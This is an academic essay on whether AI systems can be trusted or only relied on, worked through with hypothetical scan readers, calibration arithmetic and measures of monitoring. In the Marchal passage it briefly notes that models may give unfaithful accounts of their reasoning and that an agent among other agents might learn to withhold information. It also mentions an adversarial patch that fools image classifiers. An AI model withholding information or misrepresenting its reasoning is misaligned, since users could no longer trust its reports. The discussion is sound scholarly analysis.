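The main objection to computational reliabilism concerns rare but serious failures. A system might agree with oncologists on cancer diagnoses and then tell one patient with cancer that they are healthy. It would still count as reliable by the reliabilist's standard, and Durán and Pozzi question whether doctors would be entitled to keep relying on it. A single error cannot settle the matter, since oncologists also miss cancers. But Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs have scientific value "more often than not", which is too low a standard for diagnosis. No hospital would buy a scan reader that was right 51 per cent of the time. How reliable a system needs to be depends on how much an error would harm the patient, and none of the three indicators measures that.

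They also worry about what they call "the tyranny of the few". Evaluators never have all the relevant indicators, so the few they do have carry too much weight. The problem is worse when the company selling a system chooses which indicators to publish.

The approach can still help the hospital choose between readers with equal scores. Suppose A's maker has published tests on five makes of scanner and the history of earlier versions in other hospitals, while B's maker has published nothing. The hospital then has better grounds for relying on A. But B may be just as dependable, and if its maker released its files, the hospital's grounds for relying on B might improve without any change to B. The standard of known grounds therefore applies to a system together with its documentation. It also bears on the dispute between Baron and Fan about whether a good record can justify relying on a system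 that nobody can explain, because Durán and Formanek treat a record as only one of four sources of evidence.

### The case for stopping at reliability

Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that reliability is all we should ask of an AI system, provided that the system communicates how reliable it is. They consider a system reliable if it is consistently competent, meaning that it succeeds at its task and would also succeed in relevant situations that have not arisen. They define moral trustworthiness as doing the right thing for the right reasons. They think that no current AI system can do this, because none can recognise moral reasons or care about them, and that it would not help much if one could.

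One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores telephone reports of child mistreatment by how likely child welfare services are to become involved in the long term. If the score reaches a certain threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides whether to investigate, using the score and information the tool cannot take into account, such as signs that parents in a custody battle are reporting each other in retaliation. It is difficult for the screener to know when the score is accurate.

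Dorsch and Deroy ask us to imagine replacing the tool with a perfectly moral person. The screener would not necessarily be better off. Being moral does not teach anyone which facts predict harm to a child, or help a colleague tell that person's accurate assessments from inaccurate ones. Emotions would not help either. If the tool reported that fear, rather than sadness, had led it to a score of 15 out of 20, the screener would still have to find out what had caused the fear.

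Dorsch and Deroy do think that moral trustworthiness is useful where reliability is unknown. You might let your partner cut your hair for the first time, with no evidence that they can do it, because you know they will be careful and wouldn't want to upset you. In such cases, good character substitutes for a track record. But developers train and test programs like the Allegheny tool on cases with known outcomes, so a track record already exists and nobody needs a substitute. Dorsch and Deroy conclude that scientists and policymakers should speak of trustworthiness only when they mean something more than reliability.

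This argument is convincing about the screener's difficulty, but it leaves out one advantage of a perfectly moral colleague, who would volunteer their doubts, including doubts about matters the screener had not thought to ask about. Dorsch and Deroy want the machine to do part of this, without being virtuous, by giving a confidence level beside its score. A screener should respond differently to a score of 18 out of 20 if the tool is 80 per cent confident in it than if it is 20 per cent confident. The tool could also explain itself, for example by reporting that its confidence would fall to 20 per cent if a parent's recent drug charges were not in the file. Dorsch and Deroy cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people judge when to follow an AI system's advice.

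However, one of the scores they propose could not do this job. The F1 score combines precision, the share of a system's positive results that are correct, with recall, the share of real positives that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score describes performance on a whole test set, so it would be the same for every family the screener considers. Scan readers A and B, which are right equally often and make the same kinds of errors, have identical F1 scores. A score can help people decide which answers to doubt only if it varies from case to case and is lower where errors are more common. The probability estimates that Dorsch and Deroy also mention are better candidates.

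Their argument also applies only to programs that have a known right answer to learn from, as they acknowledge. The Allegheny tool does, but it learns from whether child welfare services became involved with a family, which differs from whether a child was in danger. It could predict involvement very well, with perfectly calibrated confidence, and still mislead a screener who wants to know whether a child is in danger.

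### Calibration and the two scan readers

Calibration is the match between the confidence a system states and how often it is right. If a system is perfectly calibrated, then 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 80 per cent are correct, and likewise for every other level of confidence that it uses. In symbols, for every stated confidence p:

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

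Suppose A and B each flag 100 of the hospital's 1,000 test scans as uncertain. A's flagged scans contain 40 of its 50 errors, and B's contain only 5 of its 50.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all 1,000 scans | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Right on the 100 flagged scans | 60 (60%) | 95 (95%) |
| Right on the 900 unflagged scans | 890 (98.9%) | 855 (95%) |

A's flags are informative. If a radiologist rereads the 100 scans A flagged and corrects every error among them, the total rises to 990 correct answers out of 1,000. Doing the same for B brings the total to 955. B's flags are no more informative than random ones, because B is right 95 per cent of the time on both flagged and unflagged scans.

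A common way to measure calibration is to group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a flag from either reader means "60 per cent confident" and no flag means "98.9 per cent confident". A's error is then zero. B's confidence is 35 percentage points too low on the flagged tenth of the scans and 3.9 points too high on the rest, which gives an average error of 7 points (0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 3.9).

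B's maker could remove that error without improving B, by having it state a confidence of 95 per cent on every scan. B would then be perfectly calibrated, but the radiologist would still not know which scans to check. The hospital therefore needs the stated confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as to be accurate on average. Dorsch and Deroy explain that psychologists make a similar distinction about people, between metacognitive sensitivity, which is the ability to tell one's own correct judgements from one's incorrect ones, and metacognitive bias, which is a general tendency to be overconfident or underconfident.

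A single measure can reflect both. Each scan counts as 1 if the reader was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the measure is the average squared difference between that number and the reader's stated confidence. Lower scores are better. If both readers are perfectly calibrated, A scores 0.034 and B, which states 95 per cent every time, scores 0.0475. The readers have the same accuracy and the same calibration error, so the difference comes entirely from A's ability to sort the scans.

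The collapse objection is strong here. Flagging one's own likely errors is a task, and A is more reliable at it than B. Once the hospital requires systems to flag doubtful scans, stated uncertainty seems to be fully covered by reliability. This makes it a less distinctive notion than known grounds, which concern how well placed the evaluators are to predict performance they have not seen. The hospital still learned something important that the accuracy figure had left out.

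Stated uncertainty also depends on known grounds. All the figures above come from the hospital's current scanner. Suppose that A is right on 94 per cent of the scans from a new machine, but its flags there pick out errors no better than chance. A will then be wrong on 6 per cent of unflagged scans instead of 1.1 per cent. A radiologist who has learned to leave unflagged scans alone will miss more than five times as many errors among them, and A will give no warning of the change. The validation and robustness tests that Durán and Formanek describe can check whether the flags still pick out errors on a new scanner.

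Language models are harder to assess than scan readers because they answer in free text and often give no figure for their confidence. Evaluators can ask a model questions with known answers, have it give a probability that each of its answers is right, and compare the probabilities with the results as above. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, report that models tend to be overconfident and often misjudge the limits of what they know. The studies they cite for overconfidence date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. They recommend that developers reward models for describing their uncertainty accurately, as well as for being right. This is sensible in any case, because training will favour guessing if a correct answer earns a reward and both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance earn nothing.

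### Trust in a source of information

People consult both scan readers and chatbots to find something out. Alvarado (2023), in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, argues that the only kind of trust that fits AI is epistemic trust, a term taken from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt. Alvarado defines it as trust placed in something strictly because of its capacity to provide information or convey knowledge.

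Alvarado's argument starts from the idea that we classify most artefacts by what they do. A corkscrew removes corks, a bulldozer extends our physical abilities, and a telescope extends our ability to perceive. AI is first and foremost an epistemic technology, in Alvarado's view, because people design and use it to extend their capacities as knowers. If we trust it at all, then, we should trust it as an epistemic technology, and not in the way we trust a friend, a medicine, or a doctor as someone who provides care. Alvarado leaves open whether any AI system deserves epistemic trust.

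Dorsch and Deroy use "trust" only in its moral sense and allow that purely epistemic trust in AI might be justified, so they and Alvarado disagree less than their titles suggest. A more serious difficulty for Alvarado is that many AI systems now do more than provide information. Marchal and colleagues describe agents that carry out multi-step tasks and act on a user's behalf with little supervision. Someone whose agent books a flight relies on it to act, and "source of information" describes that relationship badly. Alvarado's conclusion fits the two scan readers much better than it fits such agents.

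Even for them, it may be hard to keep epistemic trust free of moral content. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that Wilholt's own argument that scientists must trust one another concerns values. Researchers constantly have to choose which risks of error to run, and their colleagues have to trust that those choices are acceptable. Similarly, someone decided how many false alarms a scan reader should give to avoid missing one tumour, and a doctor who accepts the reader's result also accepts that decision. Two error rates can express the decision openly, but they do not show that it was right.

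Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, try to answer the question Alvarado leaves open. They focus on "epistemic AI agents", systems that pursue goals such as gathering or testing information without sustained human input, and that affect what people come to know. They argue that such agents should be demonstrably competent and falsifiable, and should behave in epistemically virtuous ways.

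Besides getting facts right, a competent agent should distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and should be able to explain why experts disagree. It also has to keep up with events. If it learns that the new pope is Leo XIV, it should update whatever else depends on that, such as the views it attributes to the Church. When its information comes from other agents, it should assess how good those sources are.

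Falsifiability means that people can check an agent's claims and show when they are wrong. On request, an agent should give the evidence for a conclusion, the tools it used, the weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a language model writes out may be a plausible story and not a faithful account of how it reached its answer. This is a serious problem, but it affects only part of what they ask for. If a scan reader reports that a nodule has grown since March and that its diagnosis depends on this growth, a radiologist can check the claim by measuring the nodule on the March scan, whether or not the report describes what went on inside the program. Of the three properties, falsifiability adds most to reliability because it gives the radiologist a way to object to a particular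 answer.

Marchal and colleagues use "epistemic virtues" to mean truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and readiness to revise one's beliefs. On their functionalist view, a system that reliably behaves in these ways has what matters, whatever its internal states. This makes the virtues testable, but the tests have to include situations in which the system would benefit from misleading someone. They point out that current systems pursue accuracy mostly as a means to some other goal, such as reward in training, and that an agent working among other agents might learn that withholding information is the best strategy. An evaluator who suspects this will also want to know what the system is aiming for.

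Meeting all three requirements could make a system harder to use. Marchal and colleagues cite evidence that people given complicated explanations sometimes ignore them and sometimes become too confident in the system merely because it gave an explanation. They suggest letting users view the evidence for a claim when they want it.

Carina Newen, Emmanuel Müller and Albert Newen propose assessing an information source with a profile instead of a single verdict. AlphaGalileo's 2025 press release, *Six Criteria for the Reliability of AI*, lists the profile's dimensions: how well a system performs its core task, how transparent it is, how uncertain its data and models are, whether it is physical or virtual, how much it communicates with its users, and whether it can have obligations to them. The researchers intend the profile for people and institutions as well as machines. They find severe deficits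 on most dimensions in systems such as ChatGPT, which can, for example, invent information without making this clear.

A profile is a good idea, since an average could hide that fault behind good performance elsewhere. But some of the dimensions seem out of place in a profile of reliability. A chatbot with a body or a more engaging manner is no more likely to be right about a drug dose, although its users may be more inclined to believe it. Only the first three dimensions would help someone decide whether to accept an answer.

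Pritchard takes a harsher view of chatbots as sources. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text and other content, may be accurate with high probability, but Pritchard holds that it is an unsafe source, so trusting it cannot give anyone knowledge. This seems too strong as a claim about all generative AI, because safety can vary from one question to another. A model whose training data names the capital of France many thousands of times could not easily give the wrong city. The same model might give a different date each time it is asked for the birthday of a minor official. Evaluators can test for this by repeating and rewording questions. A model that answers correctly only on some wordings is unsafe on that question, like the parachute with the fraying cord.

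### Answering for one's word

When a person tells us something, we can ask for more than accuracy. Pritchard proposes that, at a minimum, someone we trust as an informant must present what they believe to be true. A liar fails this condition even if the lie happens to be true. A creationist who teaches evolution well, but only because the job requires it, also fails. Pupils who later learned what this teacher believed might feel betrayed.

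Pritchard argues that generative AI cannot meet the condition because it does not understand what it presents, and so can neither believe nor disbelieve it. In this respect a chatbot is more like a thermometer than a liar. Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers think AI does understand. But the comparison may hold even if they are right, because a system could understand a great deal and still not be something anyone can hold to its word.

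Pritchard accepts that pupils can and should rely on what the creationist teacher tells them about evolution, so a source can be good even if it fails the test for interpersonal trust. But the lessons are accurate because the syllabus is accurate. If the school board rewrote the syllabus, the lessons would change too, whereas a teacher who believed in evolution on the evidence might resist. Pupils who knew this would have a reason to monitor the school board. Similarly, users of a chatbot whose answers depend on what its developers chose to reward have a reason to ask about those choices.

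Koskinen doubts that AI systems are comparable to ordinary instruments. Modern science depends on researchers accepting results that they cannot check themselves, and many philosophers think this is reasonable only because researchers can trust one another. A biologist may not understand how a microscope works, but somebody does and can take responsibility for it. Nobody fully understands how an essentially opaque AI system reaches its results, so nobody can vouch for them on that basis. Scientists then depend on the system, which Koskinen calls a quasi-agent, in the way they used to depend only on colleagues, although it cannot take responsibility as a colleague can.

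Koskinen also considers treating the scientist and the system as one extended agent, for which the scientist is answerable. In one version of this idea, the human must be able to notice when something goes wrong. Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. A scientist would probably notice if a program called a seagull a toaster, but subtler errors would get through. Another version does not require supervision, because people rely on their own memories without knowing how memory works. Koskinen replies that historians do not simply accept recollections as evidence, and that scientists must justify their claims publicly, whatever mental processes led to them. If the system is opaque, the scientist may have no such justification to give.

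Koskinen objects that Durán and Formanek's work on computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use opaque systems but leaves out who answers for the results. This is a fair criticism, though it does not show that responsibility requires full understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, yet its makers could answer for its quality and for their claims about it. The maker of an AI system that reads medical scans can likewise answer for its tests, data and stated error rates, but cannot explain and defend each verdict as a radiologist can when a colleague asks.

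An AI system that cannot answer for what it says may therefore still play a larger role than an instrument, since people accept its claims where they would once have accepted a colleague's. It can also give evidence that others can check, which no thermometer does. But when it is wrong, nobody has grounds for a complaint against it. How much this matters depends on whether anything else supports the claim. Koskinen agrees with Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless when a system only suggests a hypothesis and scientists then test the hypothesis by other means. Similarly, when a system that reads scans reports a tumour, doctors can often check the report with a biopsy. But they do not order biopsies for patients whose scans look clear, so those patients depend on the system alone unless somebody looks at their scans again.

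## Reliance without monitoring

Some philosophers think that trusting something means relying on it while checking it less. A radiologist who trusts a program, for example, takes a second look at fewer of the scans it has called clear. On this view, goodwill and commitment can explain why someone checks less, but trust does not require them, so people can trust a colleague, a program or a rope in the same sense. Baier came close to this view in later work, writing that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". This suggests comparing the two scan readers by how much monitoring each one needs, where monitoring means the time and effort people spend checking a system while they rely on it.

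### From trading programs to a measure of trust

In *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), Taddeo developed the idea for programs that trade with one another. When one program offers something another needs, the two negotiate a purchase. Taddeo treats trust as a property of this purchase, which is a relation between buyer and seller. The purchase has this property if the buyer chose the seller for its trustworthiness and can therefore reach its goal with less effort. In symbols, this is T(P(A, B, g)), where T is trust and P is A's purchase of goods g from B. The same two programs could also make the purchase without trust, for example if the buyer had no record of the seller's performance.

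The buyer decides whether a seller is trustworthy by dividing the seller's successes at similar tasks by its attempts and comparing the result with a threshold. Taddeo sets the threshold above the average performance of the programs in the system, and high enough that trusting the seller is no riskier for the buyer than doing the job itself. These counts include the seller's dealings with everyone, so a buyer can trust a seller it has never dealt with, much as people consult other users' ratings of a website.

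Trustworthiness in this sense means having a success rate that meets a set threshold. If the hospital's threshold were 94 per cent, scan readers A and B would both count as trustworthy, since each has a success rate of 95 per cent. Taddeo therefore requires only that the trusted party be reliable. Trust adds a change in the trusting party, who stops supervising.

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò extended this approach to people. Their paper *In AI we trust incrementally* describes a model that covers both trust between humans and trust in AI, with a separate analysis of epistemic and pragmatic reasons for trusting. They added the mathematics in a later paper, *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò 2023). There they count both watching for failures and stepping in to correct them as monitoring, provided that the activity uses some of the person's time, money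 or other resources and that the person planned it before beginning to rely. Rereading next year's scans is therefore monitoring, but the hospital's test of 1,000 scans before buying a reader is not, because research into whom to rely on does not count.

Their measure of trust depends on what a person expects to gain by relying, which they call the stakes:

S(m) = p(m) × G − (1 − p(m)) × L

Here m is the planned spending on monitoring, p(m) is how likely the person thinks success is at that level of monitoring, G is the gain from success and L is the loss from failure. All of these are the person's own estimates. Loi and colleagues then adopt two axioms. Other things being equal, people trust less if they monitor more, and trust more if the stakes are higher. They apply the measure only where the stakes are positive. One formula they derive is:

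t(m) = 1 / (1 + I(m)), where I(m) = ∫₀ᵐ dx / S(x)

The integral I(m) adds up the monitoring, giving each unit more weight when the stakes are low. Trust is 1 when there is no monitoring and falls towards 0 as monitoring increases.

Loi and colleagues give the example of a chief executive, Claire, who relies on her staff to complete a project. She will gain $150,000 if they succeed and lose $100,000 if they fail. She thinks they have a 60 per cent chance of succeeding without supervision, and an 86 per cent chance if she spends $65,000 supervising them. With supervision, the stakes are $115,000 (0.86 × 150,000 − 0.14 × 100,000). If her confidence rises in a straight line with her spending, I(m) is about 0.83 and her trust is 0.55, which Loi and colleagues interpret as 55 per cent of full trust.

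This figure is less objective than it looks, because it is meant to measure Claire's trust but depends partly on her own rating of that trust. The formula is one of a family of formulas that differ in how quickly trust falls as monitoring rises, and another gives Claire a trust level of 0.43. To choose between them, Loi and colleagues would ask Claire how much she trusts her staff when she monitors them only slightly.

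Claire's figures also raise a deeper problem. She expects to gain $50,000 whether or not she supervises, because supervision would raise her expected gain to $115,000 but cost $65,000. She therefore has no financial reason to prefer either plan. Yet if she decides not to supervise, her trust rises from 0.55 to 1, although neither her staff nor her opinion of them has changed.

### Appropriate and efficient reliance

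Ferrario keeps this conception of trust but starts from people's desire for their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. "Calibrated" here means that people rely on a system because of what it can actually do, not that the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

Reliance is appropriate when someone follows the system where it is right and their own judgement where the system is wrong. Following a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Reliance is efficient when it achieves its purpose without wasting much time, effort or other resources. Ferrario proposes that trust measures the efficiency of appropriate reliance, and defines a system's trustworthiness as the capability that "gives reasons to rely on the system with high levels of trust".

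Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses a program to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob follows the program when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. But before each decision, he consults the program's documentation, compares it with the latest research and interrupts his colleagues for second opinions. He has also had an engineer build an interface for examining the program's technical details. His colleagues rely on the program just as appropriately with much less effort. Bob's reliance is appropriate but inefficient, so his trust is low.

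Bob's trust could rise because he checks less, or because he becomes more confident while checking as much as before. Ferrario includes the second possibility because a hospital may require certain checks whatever Bob thinks of the program. The time Bob spends checking with his special interface lowers his trust today, but what he learns may justify checking less, and so trusting more, next month.

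A doctor cannot usually tell at the time whether relying on a program is appropriate, as Ferrario acknowledges, because a doctor who already knew the right answer would not need the program. Researchers can find out by using cases with known answers. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues propose a procedure in which people answer a question alone, see the AI system's answer, and then give a final answer. The researchers calculate two percentages:

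- Of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the system was right, the share in which the person switched to the system's answer.
- Of the cases in which the person was right at first and the system was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose a radiologist reads the hospital's 1,000 test scans alone and then sees B's answers. Of the 60 scans that she got wrong and B got right, she switches to B's answer on 45 (75 per cent). Of the 40 that she got right and B got wrong, she keeps her answer on 20 (50 per cent). Both were right on 890 scans and wrong on the other 10. She finishes with 955 correct answers, compared with 930 on her own and 950 if she had always followed B. Perfectly appropriate reliance would have given her 990.

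These percentages describe the radiologist and B together. A different radiologist might get 980 with the same program. The procedure also requires people to form a judgement before they see the system's answer, but Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, point out that medical programs increasingly give a conclusion before the doctor has reached one. A radiologist who resists B's errors after reading a scan alone may accept them when she sees B's answer first.

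### The unquestioning attitude

Bob's colleagues spend little time checking the program, but they could still worry about it all day. If they did, Nguyen would say, in line with *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, that they do not trust it. To trust something to do a job, on this view, is to have an unquestioning attitude that it will do the job. The attitude has two layers. Someone who trusts a rope immediately accepts that it will hold, and is disposed to turn aside doubts about whether to accept this. Nguyen compares trust to a resolution, which would be useless if people reconsidered it whenever they felt tempted. Strong evidence can still reopen the question. A person can also catch a friend in one mistake about a film and still trust the friend about films in general.

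Beginners at rock climbing often know that modern ropes do not break in normal use, but may be unable to stop worrying about the rope even while hanging from it. The climbing instructor Arno Ilgner has them practise falling until it bores them. According to Nguyen, they trust the rope only when they have stopped thinking about whether it will hold and can give all their attention to the climb. After a head-on car crash, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but could no longer take them for granted.

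A person may therefore question something without monitoring it, or the reverse. The frightened beginner may not check the rope. If the beginner expects to gain by relying on it, Loi and colleagues' formula sets the trust level at 1, whereas Nguyen denies that the beginner fully trusts the rope. A radiologist may reread every tenth scan because of a hospital rule without doubting the program. Nguyen would say that she trusts it, but the formula puts her trust below 1. Nguyen's account better describes how trust feels, while monitoring is easier for an evaluator to observe. An evaluator cannot tell from either the feeling or the monitoring whether the rope is sound, because a beginner may be terrified and an expert relaxed on the same rope.

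Nguyen also answers the objection that objects cannot betray us. Nguyen agrees that a collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying, but thinks people react more sharply when their memory or their car's steering fails, because they had made these part of how they think and act. The reaction resembles alienation from a part of oneself, which may well explain why it is so sharp even though it involves no complaint.

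Nguyen's discussion of gullibility is more useful to an evaluator. People who stop questioning a search engine let it direct their attention, and people who stop questioning a fitness tracker may adopt the goals it sets. The companies can then change these products without users noticing. Similarly, a radiologist who has stopped questioning the software that reads scans is unlikely to ask whether its maker has updated it. Two such programs could be equally accurate but differ in whether their makers announce updates, which a hospital can find out before buying one.

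### When checking pays

How much a hospital should check depends on the losses that errors and checks cause. Suppose a missed error causes a loss of 100 units, and a check causes a loss of 3 but catches 80 per cent of errors. If a reader's error rate is r, the expected loss per scan is 100r without a check and 3 + 20r with one.

| Error rate | Expected loss unchecked | Expected loss checked |
|---|---|---|
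| 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 3.75% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1.1% | 1.1 | 3.22 |

Checking reduces the expected loss when the error rate is above 3.75 per cent. B is wrong on 5 per cent of scans, whether or not it flags them as uncertain, so the hospital should check them all, for an expected loss of 4,000 over 1,000 scans. A is also wrong on 5 per cent of scans overall, but on only about 1.1 per cent of those it does not flag. If the hospital checks only the 100 scans that A flags, its expected loss is 2,100: 300 for the checks, 800 for the 8 flagged errors that the checks miss, and 1,000 for the 10 errors that A did not flag. Although the two readers are equally accurate, the hospital can leave 900 of A's scans unchecked.

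However, an average error rate can be misleading here. Suppose that A's error rate on unflagged scans is 9.2 per cent for a tenth of patients, perhaps because its training data included few people like them, and 0.2 per cent for everyone else. The average is still 1.1 per cent. For the smaller group, the expected loss is 9.2 without checks and 4.84 with them. The hospital should check the unflagged scans of this group but not those of other patients, which it can do only if it knows which patients are in the group.

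Hanhart and Zohar argue against teaching doctors "calibrated trust" in algorithms, partly because a program's record comes from a population, while the doctor's decision concerns one patient. They add that a radiologist's mistakes are largely unrelated from one patient to the next, but a program's mistakes can affect a whole group of patients in every hospital that uses it. They cite a test by Wong and colleagues in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a program used at hundreds of American hospitals, missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis.

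Hanhart and Zohar also object to the word "trust". If trust is reliance with relaxed checking, a course in calibrated trust teaches doctors an attitude defined by the absence of the checks the course is supposed to encourage. They would rather teach calibrated reliance, though they allow that the difference may be one of words. The difference seems mostly verbal. A doctor who relies on a system only as far as the evidence supports will still leave some of its answers unchecked, because checking everything takes time away from other patients. Their warning about averages is more important, since it affects which answers doctors should leave unchecked.

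The calculation also assumes that checks work. Loi and colleagues describe a worker who forgets or ignores every correction. Supervising this worker is a waste of money, so an employer may give them simple tasks and leave them alone because they are not trustworthy. Checking a scan reader can be wasteful too. Suppose it is wrong on 20 per cent of scans, and its answers are so hard to assess that a check catches only 10 per cent of the errors. The expected loss is 20 without checks and 21 with them. If the hospital must use this reader, it does better not to check it, even though the reader is far worse than A or B.

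Hanhart and Zohar report a study by Lebovitz and colleagues, who observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. The radiologists often disagreed with the tools, but they investigated the disagreements in only one department. Radiologists there read chest CT scans, and could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images. A single X-ray of a hand offered almost nothing to investigate. In the other two departments, radiologists accepted or dismissed the tools' answers without examining them. An evaluator who counted only how often radiologists checked the tools' answers might have mistaken this acceptance for confidence in a good system.

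Checks also show when a system has changed, a benefit that the figures above leave out. If a new scanner raised A's error rate on unflagged scans to 6 per cent, as in the earlier example, the hospital should go back to checking every scan, but it would not know this if nobody was checking unflagged scans. Checking a random 100 of them would cost 300 and would find about one error at the old rate and about five at the new one. A hospital might therefore reasonably check some scans even when no single check is worth its cost. Loi and colleagues' formula leaves out whatever a person learns from monitoring while the reliance lasts, though they allow that it can affect how much the person monitors next time.

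### What changes people's reliance

People's reliance on a language model may depend on how its answers look, and they do not usually calculate expected losses. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked people to think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations, sources and inconsistencies in the explanations seemed to affect whether people relied on an answer. The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 participants to test how these features affected reliance on correct and incorrect answers.

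Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, which reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. Which effect matters more depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious its errors are. Sources were more helpful, since people relied less on incorrect answers that came with them. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations were inconsistent.

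Users can catch some of a model's mistakes by noticing inconsistencies. For example, if an answer describes one river as longer than another but lists lengths that imply the opposite, the user can see that something is wrong without looking anything up. This only works when wrong answers contain such inconsistencies. A developer who trains a model to give more coherent explanations may reduce its mistakes but make the remaining ones harder for users to catch. The developer would need to measure both effects to know whether users were better off.

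Asking people how much they trust a system is not a good substitute for observing what they do. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens et al., 2026) reviews studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. It also describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their minds by similar amounts after advice from either. Evidence on whether making a system interpretable increases trust in it is mixed. Some of this disagreement may arise because researchers use "trust" to mean an opinion of the system, a willingness to rely on it, or actual use of it, and these can change in different directions.

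Ferrario suggests following two groups of doctors over time, one using a standard system and the other using the same system with a tool that explains its answers. The tool might take extra time at first and save time later, once the doctors had learned where the system was dependable, so a single session would show only the extra time. Ferrario acknowledges that researchers have not yet systematically tested the mathematical account of trust, so its numbers remain proposed measures of trust.

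### Careless and careful users

A radiologist who accepts everything B tells her because she is bored does no monitoring, so the formula gives her a trust level of 1 as long as she expects to gain on balance. Her confidence in B makes no difference beyond that. If her gains and losses were the same as Claire's, any chance of success above 40 per cent would be enough. The axiom that higher stakes mean more trust has no effect on people who never check. Loi and colleagues say that someone who, for lack of alternatives, relies on a party with a bad record has little trust in it, but as long as the stakes are positive, their formula gives that person a low trust level only if they do some checking.

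Ferrario can at least explain what is wrong with the bored radiologist's reliance on B. It is not calibrated, because it has nothing to do with B's capabilities. This criticism would still apply if the hospital replaced B with A and she left A's unflagged scans unchecked, even though a well-informed colleague would do the same. The two would differ once the new scanner arrived, because the colleague would know that A had been tested with the old one and would start checking again. The fault lies in the radiologist's reasons for relying on A, so the hospital could not discover it by examining A.

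Frequent checking may show only that mistakes would cause large losses. A radiologist might think A is excellent but still reread every unflagged scan. Loi and colleagues' formula for someone who is certain of success but monitors anyway, t = 1 / (1 + m/G), gives a trust level below 1, and they call this behaviour "arguably" irrational. On the figures above, checking does raise the radiologist's expected loss by 2.12 units per scan. But if a missed tumour meant a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the expected loss at an error rate of 1.1 per cent would be 11 units without a check and 5.2 with one. She would then be right to check, without thinking any less of A.

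How much people monitor a system is therefore a poor measure of the system itself. Ferrario's definition of trustworthiness is meant to provide a standard for systems, since it refers to capabilities that give people reasons to check less. Ferrario counts accuracy, safety, robustness, fairness and transparency among these capabilities. This partly answers Purves and colleagues' complaint that such lists do not explain why their items make a system worthy of trust, because an item would belong on the list if it gave people a reason to check less. The explanation fits robustness well but fairness less well, because saving radiologists time is not the reason to treat patients fairly.

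Being hard to check is a feature of the scan reader that gives the hospital a reason to check it less, but it does not make the reader trustworthy. Ferrario needs to exclude reasons of this kind. The obvious way is to count only reasons for expecting the system to succeed, but then trustworthiness becomes evidence of reliability, and the collapse objection applies. Loi and colleagues think the right reasons are those that make it fitting not to monitor someone, such as the person's conscientiousness, but they doubt that anyone can define these reasons without already relying on the idea of trust.

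An evaluator can still use this approach to ask how easily people can catch a system's errors. Suppose two programs that read scans are both wrong on 5 per cent of them and have equally uninformative flags, but one marks the suspicious area and displays the patient's previous scan beside the new one. If this reduces the loss due to each check from 3 to 1, the expected loss per checked scan falls from 4 to 2. Neither program needs goodwill, and the hospital can measure the difference. Someone who presses the collapse objection could call being easy to check one more task at which a system can be reliable. But how well a program performs this task depends on the radiologists as well as on the program.

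The hospital would need to know how many errors the radiologists catch with the marks, as well as how long they take. Explanations made Kim and colleagues' participants more likely to accept wrong answers, and a marked area on a scan might do the same by drawing attention away from a tumour elsewhere. If checks with the marks cost 1 but caught only 40 per cent of errors, the expected loss would be 4 again, and the marks would have gained the hospital nothing. To measure the effect, the hospital would have to give its radiologists scans that the reader had got wrong, with and without the marks, and count the errors they caught.

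## Commitments and contracts

Even if a hospital chooses carefully which scans to recheck, its scan reader will sometimes miss a tumour that nobody catches. The hospital may then want to know whether anyone had committed to preventing such errors or limiting how often they happen. In Katherine Hawley's account, such commitments distinguish trust from reliance. Her account is promising for AI because it does not require the trusted party to have any particular motive, but it is difficult to find a party that has made the commitment.

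### Hawley's account

Hawley's *How to be trustworthy* (2019) argues that you trust someone to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to fulfil it. You distrust them if you believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to fulfil it. If they have no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A hungry colleague might come to rely on the leftovers, but would have no grounds for complaint if there were none one day.

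*Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (Tallant, 2017) quotes an example of Hawley's set in the Wild West. There is an uneasy truce in town, but everyone knows that there are no rules in the desert, where two armed strangers meet. One may confidently predict that the other won't shoot. But since nobody has promised, even implicitly, to spare anyone in the desert, this is not a matter for trust or distrust. A stranger who did shoot would have many vices, but would not be untrustworthy.

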